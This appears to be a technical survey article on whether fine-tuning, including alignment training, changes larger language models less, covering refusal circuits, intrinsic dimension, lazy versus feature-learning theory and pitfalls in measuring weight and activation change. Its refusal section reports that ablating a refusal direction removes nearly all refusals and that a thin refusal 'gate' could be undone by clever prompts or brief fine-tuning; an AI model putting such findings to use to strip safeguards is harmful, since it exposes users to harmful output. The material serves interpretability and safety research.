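# Base model scale and mechanism reuse under fine-tuning

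## The claim that larger models change less, and the terms needed to test it

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token of a text, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Developers build one in two stages. In the first, pretraining, they run a very large body of text through the network, much of it from the web, and adjust the network after each batch to improve its predictions. This produces a base model, which continues text fluently but doesn't reliably answer questions or follow instructions. The second stage, post-training, includes all later training. It usually begins with instruction tuning, which is supervised fine-tuning on example requests and answers. Preference training and reinforcement learning often follow. Preference training uses data on which of two answers was better, and reinforcement learning rewards outputs that pass some test. "Fine-tuning"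 covers all of these, along with any other continued training of a pretrained model on a smaller and narrower set of data.

A base model asked how to make explosives may continue the text, while the post-trained version declines. Post-training might have produced this change by adjusting mechanisms that pretraining had already created, or by building new ones. A common view is that larger models have more reusable mechanisms, so fine-tuning needs to change less in them. If so, alignment training, the part of post-training meant to make a model safe and well behaved, would change the largest models less than the small ones whose internals researchers can study.

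### Weights, activations and circuits

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts. They stay fixed once training stops. Activations are the numbers the model computes from its weights and a particular input, so they differ from prompt to prompt. Fine-tuning changes the weights, which changes the activations.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers. Each token position carries a vector, the residual stream, and every layer adds to it twice. If $x_\ell$ is the vector entering layer $\ell$, Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, write the two additions as

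$$x_\ell^{\text{attn}} = x_\ell + a_\ell, \qquad x_{\ell+1} = x_\ell^{\text{attn}} + m_\ell.$$

The update $a_\ell$ comes from the layer's attention heads, which run in parallel and bring information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. The update $m_\ell$ comes from the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on one position at a time and transforms the information already in the stream there. Since both updates are added to the stream, a researcher can inspect one component's contribution, or delete it and see whether the output changes.

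A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on activations. If it can separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, the activations contain that distinction in readable form, whether or not the model uses it. A direction is a vector in activation space, usually the average activation on one set of prompts minus the average on another. Researchers add a direction to the stream, or remove it, to test whether a behaviour depends on it.

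A mechanism is the part of a model's computation that causes a given behaviour. A circuit is a mechanism described as specific attention heads, MLP layers and the connections between them. For example, *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham et al., 2024) traced a 7-billion-parameter model's ability to remember which box holds which object to a circuit of 72 attention heads. Mechanism reuse means that a fine-tuned behaviour uses components that already did similar work in the base model.

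Relative weight change is the size of the update divided by the size of the original weights, $\|\theta_{\text{tuned}}-\theta_{\text{base}}\| / \|\theta_{\text{base}}\|$, so a value of 0.01 means the update is one percent as large as the original weights. *LoRA* (2021) introduced low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a fine-tuning method that freezes each original weight matrix $W_0$ and learns only a product of two thin matrices, giving $W_0 + BA$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, $B$ and $A$ together hold about 131,000 numbers, under one percent of the 16.8 million in $W_0$. The rank limits how many independent directions the update can use, but not how large the update can be. LoRA's success is therefore evidence that useful updates can be simple, but not that they can be small.

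### One claim in three steps

Stated in full, the view that larger models change less has three parts:

1. By some measure, fine-tuning changes larger models less than smaller ones.
2. It does so because larger base models already contain the mechanisms that the tuned behaviour needs.
3. Alignment training of a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable systems of its day, is therefore a light adjustment.

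People often treat the measurement and its explanation as one claim. Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, fine-tuned four models on sentiment classification, translation and question answering, and compared attention patterns before and after. The average divergence ranged from about 7 to 10 in Llama-3.2-1B and from 0 to 1 in Llama-2-7B. They attribute the gap to the richer reusable features of larger models, citing earlier work on intrinsic dimension, which is roughly the smallest number of free parameters a fine-tuning run needs. But the two models come from different Llama generations, so they differ in more than size. The experiments also give a reason for caution about inferring reuse from small changes, because the layers whose attention patterns and representations changed most were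 generally not the ones containing the components that drove task performance.

A measured difference between models can also come from how heavily developers fine-tuned them. *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* (Wang, 2026) compared base and instruct versions of eight open models. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the average relative weight change was 0.045 at 0.5 billion parameters and 0.015 at 7 billion, as the claim predicts. But it was also 0.045 for Llama-3.1-8B and only 0.006 for Mistral-7B, a more than sevenfold difference between models of nearly the same size. Wang calls size, architecture and data confounded, and this spread supports that. Larger models could change less on average simply because their developers tune them more gently, without reusing more of the base model's mechanisms.

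Even if the reuse explanation is right, alignment training could still have large effects. In the single-author preprint *What a Weight Update Buys*, Shiromani (2026) measured how much a model's next-token predictions move per unit of weight change, relative to a random change of the same size. Supervised fine-tuning of Olmo-3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, moved the weights by about 0.15 of their norm and had a ratio of about 5. Released stages of direct preference optimisation (DPO), a form of preference training, moved the weights by a thousandth of their norm or less and had ratios between 378 and 22,570. The ratio is a rate, not a total, so it does not show that preference training alters a model more than supervised tuning does. It does show that a tiny update cannot be assumed to be harmless.

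Reuse may even make small updates matter more. A base model has learned from text in which people refuse, comply, lie and confess, and it presumably has mechanisms for continuing each kind of text. If training only needs to strengthen one of these mechanisms, pushing the model in the wrong direction takes as small an update as pushing it in the right one. People usually demonstrate reuse on tasks such as translation or tracking objects, which have a great many examples in pretraining text. Researchers have to check, for each behaviour, whether the same is true of the mechanisms needed for alignment.

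### A base model that learns to refuse

Base models already refuse some harmful requests before they are tuned to do so. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that, when given 100 harmful prompts, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B opened 21% of its answers with a stock refusal phrase, compared with 98% for the instruct version. There are three distinct accounts of what happened between the two versions.

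Training may have strengthened an existing circuit. If so, the heads and MLP layers behind the base model's occasional refusals would also produce the tuned model's consistent ones. The weight update would be small and would mostly rescale existing connections. Removing the base model's refusal direction from the tuned model would stop the refusals. The model would need few examples to learn to refuse, and refusals would spread first to requests the base model already sometimes declined. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024), a survey, summarised the work of its time as showing that fine-tuning enhances mechanisms without fundamentally changing them. *Fine-tuned network relies on generic representation to solve unseen cognitive task* (Lin, 2024) found something similar even for a task new to the model. A fine-tuned GPT-2 relied on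 its pretrained representations, whereas a GPT-2 trained from scratch on the task developed more specialised mechanisms.

Training may instead have added a thin gate in front of circuits it left unchanged. *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) calls this gate a wrapper. The update could again be small, but removing a few weights or a single direction would undo it. Activations would match the base model's until late in the network, or until the last token before the answer, where a direction with no counterpart in the base model would appear. The model would refuse firmly, but a clever prompt or a short run of unrelated fine-tuning would bring back the harmful answers with all their knowledge intact.

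The remaining possibility is that fine-tuning builds a new circuit. *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (2022) describes the extreme case, in which pretraining left the network with nothing that transferred to the new data, so its mechanisms had to change. If refusal were learned this way, one would expect slow learning, a larger update across many layers, and intermediate representations that no probe finds in the base model. Switching off the refusals would not restore the base model, because the fine-tuned model would also process harmful material differently.

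The weight update alone does not distinguish these well, since strengthening and gating both predict a small one. Activations distinguish them better. For refusal, Weng and colleagues studied 18 pairs of base and instruct models, from 1 to 27 billion parameters, and found that probes could already pick out harmful prompts in the base models. Post-training brought no systematic improvement in this, but it did increase the writing of refusal, meaning how far a component's update shifts the predicted next token towards refusing and away from complying. In MLP layers, this rose in all 18 pairs, and the median share of it coming from the last quarter of the network rose from 23% to 64%.

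Weng and colleagues describe this as post-training strengthening refusal writing, which sounds like amplifying an existing circuit, but one of their controls suggests that the MLP layers in base models had hardly any refusal-specific writing to strengthen. The control compared how strongly these layers pushed towards refusal words and towards matched sets of unrelated words. The ratio was 1.10 in base models, where 1 means no preference, and 4.20 after post-training.

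Experiments on directions give similar results. When Du and colleagues removed the instruct model's refusal direction, its refusals of harmful prompts fell from 98% to 1%. Removing the base model's direction instead left them at 95%. The base direction still had some effect, however. Adding it to a version of the same model that had only had supervised fine-tuning made that version refuse 85% of harmless requests, compared with 8% when it was added to the instruct model. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026), another single-author preprint, reports a cosine similarity of 0.155 in Olmo-3 between the base model's nearest precursor of a refusal direction and the final one, where 1 is identical and a matched random baseline reaches 0.07. Removing the final direction reduced refusals from 25% to zero and left the model's moral judgements roughly unchanged.

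That is close to the gate account, in which existing recognition feeds a newly built switch. Heavier alignment training seems to change more than the gate. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that fully aligned models, including Llama and Qwen instruct versions, produced far fewer harmful answers even with their refusals disabled, which a gate alone would not explain. The paper suggests that alignment training restructures how the model encodes harmfulness, but says that only a more controlled study of the training process could settle the question.

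The mechanism for one half of refusal was already present in the base model, but the mechanism for the other half was mostly absent. The gate does not appear to be specific to small models, since refusal writing rose in every pair up to 27 billion parameters.

### Two quantities inside "scale"

"Larger" usually means a higher parameter count, but models with more parameters also tend to have a higher pretraining token count, which is the amount of text the base model was trained on. The compute needed for pretraining is roughly proportional to the product of the two counts. It makes sense for a developer with more compute to increase both, because a huge network trained on little text is undertrained, and a tiny one trained on ever more text stops improving much.

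The difference between parameters and pretraining tokens matters for mechanism reuse. More parameters let a model hold more mechanisms at once, while more tokens give it more chances to learn them, especially rare ones. In the synthetic experiments of Jain and colleagues, how often a task appeared in pretraining affected whether the model learned it at all. If reuse depends on tokens, a small model pretrained on very many tokens for its size should reuse mechanisms as a large model does, but if reuse depends on parameters, it should not.

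Comparing models within a family, a set of sizes released together with similar architecture, data and recipe, removes some but not all of the confusion. If a developer trains every size on the same text, the larger models see fewer tokens per parameter. Mixture-of-experts models add a further complication because they send each token through only some of their weights, so their active parameter count is much lower than their total.

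Following one model through pretraining holds size fixed and isolates the effect of the number of training tokens. Reblitz-Richardson did this with Olmo-3. The similarity between the model's representation of moral content and its final form rose steadily, from 0.869 early in pretraining to 0.999 at the end. The refusal precursor also stabilized, but its similarity to the eventual refusal direction stayed between 0.139 and 0.155 across 13 late checkpoints. At least at that size, more text near the end of pretraining did not bring the base model closer to the refusal gate that post-training would build.

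### Kinds of evidence

Theory gives reasons to expect the amount of change to vary with model size, and comparisons of weights and activations in released models test whether it does. Circuit studies test the reuse explanation directly by checking whether the same components perform the task after tuning. Controlled pretraining experiments vary the number of training tokens and parameters separately. Behavioural experiments relevant to alignment look for emergent misalignment or elasticity. Emergent misalignment is broadly harmful behaviour after fine-tuning on a narrow harmful task. Elasticity is a tuned model's tendency to drift back towards its pretraining behaviour when trained further.

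## Theoretical reasons to expect smaller changes in larger models

Two theoretical arguments suggest that fine-tuning should change larger models less. One concerns how many directions the weights need to move in, and the other how far they need to move.

### How many directions fine-tuning needs

Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, asked why plain gradient descent can tune a model with hundreds of millions of weights on a few thousand examples. They took away almost all of the model's freedom to change and looked at what it could still learn. They froze the $D$ pretrained weights $\theta_0$ and trained only $d$ new numbers, the vector $z$, which a fixed random matrix $M$ spreads over all the weights:

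$$\theta = \theta_0 + Mz, \qquad z \in \mathbb{R}^d,\quad d \ll D.$$

Each column of $M$ is a random direction in weight space, and $z$ sets how far the model moves along each one. Training starts at $z=0$, which is the base model. The authors repeated the training for many values of $d$ and estimated the intrinsic dimension as $d_{90}$, the smallest value that reached 90% of the score of full fine-tuning. If full fine-tuning reaches 85% accuracy, for instance, the target is 76.5%. The authors expect the true intrinsic dimension to be lower, because random directions are a crude choice.

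They started with BERT and RoBERTa, two families of encoders, which learn to fill in missing words rather than continue a text. The two tasks were MRPC, judging whether two sentences are paraphrases (about 3,700 training pairs), and QQP, judging whether two questions mean the same thing (about 363,000).

| Model | $d_{90}$ on MRPC | $d_{90}$ on QQP |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 1,608 | 8,030 |
| BERT-Large | 1,037 | 1,200 |
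| RoBERTa-Base | 896 | 896 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 207 | 774 |

The 207 numbers for RoBERTa-Large take up less than a kilobyte. So little information, spread over random directions, seems unlikely to specify a new paraphrase detector, so most of what the tuned model does must come from the base model. Intrinsic dimension is therefore better evidence for reuse than the size of a weight update.

The claim about size comes from a wider comparison of publicly available models from eight families, including T5, BART and XLNet. Their $d_{90}$ on MRPC fell as parameter count rose, and other datasets showed the same trend. The models differed in pretraining as well as size, although the abstract describes the comparison as being made after a fixed number of pretraining updates. According to the paper, the right design would fix the pretraining method and vary only the size, but training so many models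 was too expensive.

The table gives a reason to worry about the pooling. RoBERTa-Base is smaller than BERT-Large but has a lower $d_{90}$ on both tasks. On QQP, BERT-Base needs nine times as many directions as RoBERTa-Base, a model of similar size. Going from RoBERTa-Base to RoBERTa-Large cuts $d_{90}$ by more than three quarters on MRPC but only 14% on QQP. Better pretraining seems to matter at least as much as more parameters.

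Another experiment in the paper held model size fixed by pretraining one RoBERTa-Base from scratch for 200,000 steps and measuring $d_{90}$ on six datasets every 10,000 steps. $d_{90}$ fell steadily, although pretraining did not include those tasks, and easier tasks had lower values throughout. This is clean evidence that more pretraining makes later tasks simpler to learn, but it doesn't test the effect of model size.

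A low $d$ could also mean that a model needs fewer examples. The paper derives a bound in which the gap between training and test error grows at most in proportion to $\sqrt{d/m}$ for $m$ examples, whatever the value of $D$. On MRPC, $\sqrt{d/m}$ is about 0.66 for BERT-Base and 0.24 for RoBERTa-Large. The bound covers only models trained inside the random subspace, so it doesn't directly explain ordinary fine-tuning. All the models date from 2020 or earlier, most are encoders, and none of the tasks resembles learning to refuse.

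Intrinsic dimension, like the rank in LoRA, does not limit how far the weights move. Most random directions have little to do with the task, so if a model's outputs respond linearly to its $D$ weights, producing a given change with $d$ random directions takes an update about $\sqrt{D/d}$ times as long as the shortest possible one. For RoBERTa-Large, with about 355 million weights and $d = 207$, the update is roughly 1,300 times as long.

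### How far the weights need to move

The argument about distance starts from the assumption that fine-tuning moves the weights so little that a first-order expansion around the base model describes the result:

$$f(x;\theta) \approx f(x;\theta_0) + \langle \nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0),\ \theta-\theta_0\rangle.$$

Here $f(x;\theta)$ is the model's output on input $x$. The model is now a linear function of its weights, though still a complicated function of its input. The gradients $\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)$ act as fixed features, and training only adjusts how they are combined. Theorists call this the lazy regime. They also call it the kernel regime, because the result of training depends on the gradients only through their inner products, $K(x,x') = \langle \nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0), \nabla_\theta f(x';\theta_0)\rangle$, a function known as the neural tangent kernel.

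Suppose that fine-tuning has to change the outputs on the training examples by a vector $\Delta y$. With a squared loss and small steps, gradient descent in the linearised model finds the shortest update that does this, and its length is

$$\|\Delta\theta\| = \sqrt{\Delta y^\top K^{-1} \Delta y}.$$

The parameter count $D$ does not appear. In the scaling that theorists use for this argument, $K$ settles to a fixed value as the network gets wider, so the update keeps roughly the same length. Each weight has a typical size of one, so the length of the whole weight vector grows as $\sqrt{D}$. The relative weight change is then

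$$\frac{\|\Delta\theta\|}{\|\theta_0\|} \approx \frac{\sqrt{\Delta y^\top K^{-1} \Delta y}}{\sqrt{D}}.$$

In a model with 100 times as many parameters, the relative change in the weights is 10 times smaller. Intuitively, each weight has to move less because more weights contribute to the change in the model's output. Real networks start with smaller weights than this scaling assumes, but rescaling a layer shrinks its weights and their updates by the same factor, so the relative change stays the same.

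The factor $\sqrt{D}$ does not depend on pretraining. *On the Cone Effect in the Learning Dynamics* (2025) cites a series of proofs that networks with far more parameters than they need can reach zero training loss while their parameters barely move. These networks start from random weights, so they have no mechanisms to reuse. Larger models should therefore show smaller relative changes even if they reuse nothing.

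Reuse would make the numerator smaller. A base model that can nearly do the task needs only a small $\Delta y$, and one whose gradients already line up with the task can produce that $\Delta y$ with a shorter update. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2022) formalizes this intuition for tasks posed as filling in a blank, such as completing "It was" with "great" or "terrible" after a film review. It calls a task natural if the base model's error signal, the derivative of the loss with respect to the output, goes to zero on every example as the network gets wider. It proves that fine-tuning on natural tasks becomes lazy as width grows. Weight updates are proportional to the error signal, so a model that is nearly right receives only small updates, and its gradient features stay fixed.

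This theorem is the closest theory comes to the claim that larger models change less because they already have what fine-tuning requires. But it assumes that they already have it, which looks doubtful for alignment training. A wider base model would predict web text better, though it would not necessarily refuse more often.

### The limit in which activations keep changing

Whether a network trains lazily as it widens depends on how its initial weights and learning rates scale with the width $n$, the number of coordinates in an activation vector. *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (Yang and Hu, 2020) proves that, for multilayer perceptrons, every stable scaling in which the network learns at all leads to one of two limits. In the kernel limit, small changes to the weights alter the output, but each activation coordinate changes by an amount proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$,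 which approaches zero as $n$ grows. In the feature-learning limit, each coordinate changes by about the same amount at every width. The paper also proposes the maximal update parametrization, a scaling that lets every layer change as much as it can without the activations blowing up.

The weights still move less in relative terms in the feature-learning limit. An $n \times n$ weight matrix inside the network starts with random entries of size about $1/\sqrt{n}$. When it multiplies an activation vector whose entries have size about one, the $n$ contributions to each output have random signs and mostly cancel, leaving a sum of about $\sqrt{n} \times 1/\sqrt{n} = 1$. The update has entries of size only about $1/n$, but training aligns them with the activations, so the contributions add up to about $n \times 1/n = 1$. The update therefore affects the next layer about as much as the original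 matrix does, although its Frobenius norm is smaller by a factor of about $\sqrt{n}$.

Parameter count grows roughly with the square of width, so a model with 100 times as many parameters is about 10 times wider. In the feature-learning limit, its relative weight change would be about three times smaller than the smaller model's, but its activations would change just as much. A small weight update in a large model is therefore compatible with both strong reuse and substantial internal change.

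The kernel limit cannot describe all of a language model's training. Yang and Hu show that a network pretrained in that limit is no better for transfer learning than one with random weights, because pretraining leaves its features unchanged. In their word-embedding experiment, the embeddings of American cities and states were essentially random in the kernel limit, whereas feature-learning networks separated the two groups more clearly as they got wider. A base model can have mechanisms worth reusing only if pretraining changed its features. Fine-tuning could still be lazy, since it starts from pretrained weights rather than random ones.

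Whether fine-tuning is lazy depends on developers' choices as well as model size. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes how the same finite network can either train lazily or learn features, depending on how training scales its output. *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (2026) attributes the feature learning seen in ordinary networks to their finite width and to step sizes larger than the kernel analysis allows. For LoRA, *The Impact of Initialization on LoRA Finetuning Dynamics* (2024) notes that the initialization and learning rate must scale with width for the features to keep changing without becoming unstable. A low learning rate may push a large model into the lazy regime regardless of the mechanisms it contains.

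Laziness and reuse can also come apart. Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, solved the mathematics of pretraining followed by fine-tuning in a toy model, the diagonal linear network, which gives each input feature its own small hidden weight and output weight. In their solution, how cheaply fine-tuning can use feature $i$ depends on a number $k_i$. When the initial weights in pretraining are very small, their formula simplifies to

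$$\sqrt{k_i} \approx 2(1+\lambda)\,|\hat\beta_i| + \gamma^2,$$

where $\hat\beta_i$ is the feature's strength after pretraining, $\gamma$ is the size of the new output weights, and $\lambda$ runs from $-1$ to $1$ and compares the initial scale of the two layers. A larger $k_i$ makes a feature cheaper to use, so fine-tuning prefers features that mattered in pretraining. That is reuse. But a larger $k_i$ also makes learning lazier, so the more the network leans on its old features, the less it refines them.

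In an intermediate regime, the toy model both reuses its pretrained features and changes them. Reaching this regime depends on initializing the earlier layer with relatively small weights, which brings $\lambda$ close to $-1$. The same initialization choices also affected generalization in experiments on image classifiers and on small transformers trained on modular arithmetic. The theory covers only the toy model, but that is enough to refute the idea that reusing pretrained features means leaving them unchanged.

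### Tests on fine-tuned language models

Malladi and colleagues tested the lazy account on RoBERTa-Base with 14 classification tasks, 16 or 64 training examples per label, and five random training sets for each. They replaced fine-tuning with a regression on the base model's gradients, which consistently reached at least 90% of the fine-tuned performance on 12 tasks. On eight of these, fine-tuning was also lazy by their criteria. Those criteria were generous, since the linearised model had to recover only half of the improvement from fine-tuning.

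The failures fit the theory fairly well. With 16 examples per label, the gradient regression scored 88.3% on film-review sentiment against 89.0% for fine-tuning, but on classifying question types it scored 56.0% against 80.3%. The prompt for question types was a bare colon, which did little to connect the task to what the base model had already learned. News classification was unusual because the gradient regression could solve it, but the best learning rate for the Adam optimiser was large enough to take fine-tuning out of the lazy regime.

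In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (NeurIPS 2025), Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues kept fine-tuning close to the base model by adding a penalty proportional to $\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2$ to the loss. They proved an upper bound on the gap between the tuned model and its linearised version, then trained RoBERTa-Base with LoRA at eight penalty strengths. On a grammar-judgement task, a moderate penalty reduced the distance from the pretrained weights from 0.96 without a penalty to 0.35, and the gap between the tuned and linearised models' outputs from 1.47 to 1.12. Accuracy stayed at about 80%, but the strongest penalty lowered it to 75%.

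Good solutions evidently existed close to the base model, at least for an easy task. But the title overstates what the experiment shows. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues say that their linearity analysis applies only to fine-tuning with the explicit penalty, and leave open whether ordinary fine-tuning is close to linear. Even the penalised models were far from identical to their linear versions.

Neither set of fine-tuning experiments tests the effect of model size. RoBERTa-Base has about 125 million parameters, and the additional models in the NeurIPS paper, GPT-2 and OPT-125M, are also small. The paper used them to check whether a property of the kernel predicts accuracy, and did not compare linearity across sizes. The claim that fine-tuning becomes more linear in larger language models therefore depends on the theorem and its assumption about base-model competence.

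### Predictions that would separate the two limits

The two limits give different predictions for several measurable quantities. The table lists these predictions for a model 10 times wider, with about 100 times as many parameters, after the same fine-tuning.

| Measurement | Lazy limit | Feature-learning limit |
|---|---|---|
| Relative weight change | 10 times smaller | about 3 times smaller |
| Change in each activation coordinate | about 3 times smaller | about the same |
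| Gap between the tuned model and its linearised version | shrinks | persists |
| Gradient features before and after tuning | nearly identical | clearly different |

Activation change is the most useful of these measures for distinguishing the lazy and feature-learning limits, because only the lazy limit predicts that it shrinks in larger models. Both limits predict that weight change shrinks, but at different rates. Between the 0.5- and 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models that Wang compared, the lazy limit predicts that it shrinks by a factor of about 3.7, and the feature-learning limit by about 1.9. The measured factor of three falls between these predictions, and the models also differ in depth.

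A fair test would pretrain models that differ only in width on the same text, then fine-tune them with an explicit rule for scaling the learning rate. Without such a rule, smaller changes in larger models might only reflect a developer's cautious choice of learning rate. Varying the learning rate offers another check. The change in output from one training step is proportional to the learning rate in the lazy limit, but not in the feature-learning limit, because there several layers change at once and their changes multiply.

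Malladi and colleagues also propose a test that requires no fine-tuning. It compares two base models with the same depth and pretraining but different widths, and checks whether the error signal on a task's examples is smaller in the wider one. A smaller signal is necessary for their theorem to apply, though not sufficient. Researchers could run the test on refusals as easily as on film reviews. If the signal shrinks with width for reviews but not for refusals, the theorem gives no reason to expect alignment training to change larger models less.

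## How to compare amounts of change between models of different size

Every common measure of how much fine-tuning changed a model can depend on the model's width, even when training had the same effect on the behaviour of wide and narrow models. A wide model can therefore look less changed than a narrow one for purely arithmetical reasons, or more changed under another measure or learning rate.

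### Measuring a weight update

For an $n \times n$ weight matrix $W$, let $\Delta W$ be the tuned matrix minus the base one. The raw update norm is the Frobenius norm $\|\Delta W\|_F$, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Relative weight change divides the raw norm by $\|W\|_F$. Per-parameter change divides the raw norm by $n$, the square root of the number of entries, which gives the typical size of the change in a single weight.

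The spectral norm is the largest factor by which a matrix can lengthen a vector. A matrix of random numbers acts on all $n$ directions about equally, so its Frobenius norm is much larger than its spectral norm. A rank-one matrix acts on a single direction, so its two norms are equal.

Updates look more like the rank-one case. In *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning*, Yang, Simon and Bernstein (2023) point out that a gradient step on a single example changes each matrix by exactly rank one, along the activation vector that entered the layer, so the update acts on those activations at full strength. They also measured the stable rank of updates, the squared ratio of Frobenius to spectral norm, in image classifiers 300 units wide. It stayed below 10 out of a possible 300, even with large batches. A fine-tuning run adds up thousands of such steps, so its total update will have a higher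 rank, and the rank-one case is a simplification.

### An update with the same effect at two widths

Suppose the entries of an $n \times n$ base weight matrix $W$ have a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is typical at the start of training. Then $\|W\|_F$ is about $\sqrt{n}$, or 45 at width 2,048 and 91 at width 8,192. Suppose fine-tuning adds a rank-one update with a spectral norm of 0.1. Its Frobenius norm is also 0.1, so the relative weight change is about 0.22% at width 2,048 and 0.11% at width 8,192.

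If an activation vector $x$ lines up with the update $\Delta W$, the layer's output changes by about 10% at both widths, because $Wx$ is about as long as $x$ and $\Delta W x$ is a tenth as long. Someone who looked only at relative weight change would conclude that the wider model had changed half as much.

The relative weight change shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$ here, as it does in the feature-learning limit, so multiplying it by $\sqrt{n}$ gives a fairer comparison. Wang measured a threefold drop between Qwen2.5 models that are 896 and 3,584 units wide, and this correction reduces the drop to a factor of 1.5. The correction assumes that the rank of the update does not grow with width, and it is too strong if the rank does grow.

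### An update that moves every weight equally

Now suppose that fine-tuning moves every weight by 0.001 at both widths. This is roughly what happens when a developer uses the same learning rate for every model size. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) explains that Adam, the usual optimiser, rescales each gradient so that a weight typically moves by at most about the learning rate per step. At a learning rate of 0.00002, moving a weight by 0.001 takes about 50 steps in a consistent direction.

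The relative weight change at width $n$ is now $0.001 \times \sqrt{n}$, which is 4.5% at width 2,048 and 9.1% at width 8,192. The trend has reversed because the wider model's weights are smaller, so the same change is a larger fraction of each weight. No mechanism in either model explains the reversal.

| Measure | Same effect: width 2,048 | Same effect: width 8,192 | Same movement: width 2,048 | Same movement: width 8,192 |
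|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw update norm | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.0 | 8.2 |
| Relative weight change | 0.22% | 0.11% | 4.5% | 9.1% |
| Per-parameter change | 0.00005 | 0.00001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Spectral norm | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.09 to 2.0 | 0.18 to 8.2 |

The spectral norms for equal movement are ranges because they depend on the signs of the changes. If the signs are random, most of the changes cancel when the matrix multiplies an activation vector. If the signs line up with the activations, the change in the layer's output is about twice the original output at width 2,048 and eight times at width 8,192. The same learning rate therefore changes the wider model's output more. To keep the effect constant with Adam, a developer has to make the learning rate inversely proportional to width. If only one of two teams does this, they could fine-tune the same two models and report opposite trends.

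### Updates that rounding hides

Developers usually release weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with eight significant binary digits. Near 0.02, neighbouring values in this format are about 0.00012 apart. If a weight starts at one of these values and moves by less than about 0.00006, rounding returns it to its starting value, and a comparison of the saved files shows no change. *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* (2026), a paper about models that control robots, gives the general rule that rounding removes every update smaller than 1/512 of the weight and some updates up to 1/256 of it.

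The rank-one update with a spectral norm of 0.1 has tiny entries. If they are all the same size and the base weights are normally distributed, about 48% of the weights would look unchanged after rounding at width 2,048 and about 72% at width 8,192. Before rounding, the update changes the activations that line up with it by 10% in both models.

Rounding affects any study that counts unchanged weights. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) reports that supervised fine-tuning typically left 0.6% to 18.8% of weights unchanged in bfloat16, whereas reinforcement learning left 36% to 92% unchanged. These counts do not show that reinforcement learning adjusts only a small part of the network. In five models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, Miahi and Belilovsky found that about 99% of parameters receive a nonzero gradient at each step of reinforcement learning, while about 99% of the rounded weights stay the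 same. They attribute this to the small learning rates that keep reinforcement learning stable, which make most updates too small to change a weight stored in bfloat16.

Most training software keeps a 32-bit copy of the weights, so small steps add up until they cross a rounding boundary. Without that copy, the steps are lost. In the robot models, rounding erased 79% to 99% of updates at a learning rate of 0.0001, and at least 96% at 0.00001. A model trained without the copy does change less, but only because of how the computer stores numbers. When the 32-bit copy is available, it is the better one to use for measuring weight change.

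### Measuring activations and attention

Comparing activations avoids some of these problems. A researcher runs the same prompts, called the probe set, through the base and tuned models and records one layer's activations from each. This gives two matrices, $X$ and $Y$, with a row for each prompt and a column for each unit.

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) measures whether the two models agree about which prompts are similar to each other. After subtracting the mean from every column, it is

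$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F},$$

where 1 means the same geometry. Rotating all the activations, or multiplying them by a constant, leaves it unchanged. If fine-tuning only made a layer's activations uniformly larger, CKA would therefore show no change.

Procrustes distance centres both matrices, scales them to a Frobenius norm of 1, rotates one to fit the other as closely as possible, and measures the remaining gap. It runs from 0, meaning the same geometry, to $\sqrt{2}$.

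Neither formula contains width explicitly, and with enough prompts both should give the same result for the same proportional change at any width. With too few prompts, they favour wide models. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximation for unrelated random data, which simplifies for two matrices with $n$ columns and $N$ prompts to

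$$\text{CKA} \approx \frac{n}{n+N+1}.$$

With 290 prompts, CKA between unrelated random matrices would be about 0.73 at width 768 and 0.93 at width 4,096, so the wider model would look much better preserved because of its width alone. Procrustes distance has a similar problem, because a rotation can line up even unrelated activations when the width is much larger than the number of prompts.

The problem is milder in real models, whose activations vary mostly along a few directions. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (Billa, 2026) reports a CKA of about 0.08 between the base and tuned versions of Pythia-160m at one middle layer, after training on sentence similarity. Random data of the same size (290 prompts, 768 units) would have given 0.73. The bias still matters when the measured changes are small, because a difference between 0.97 at one model size and 0.99 at another could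 come from width alone.

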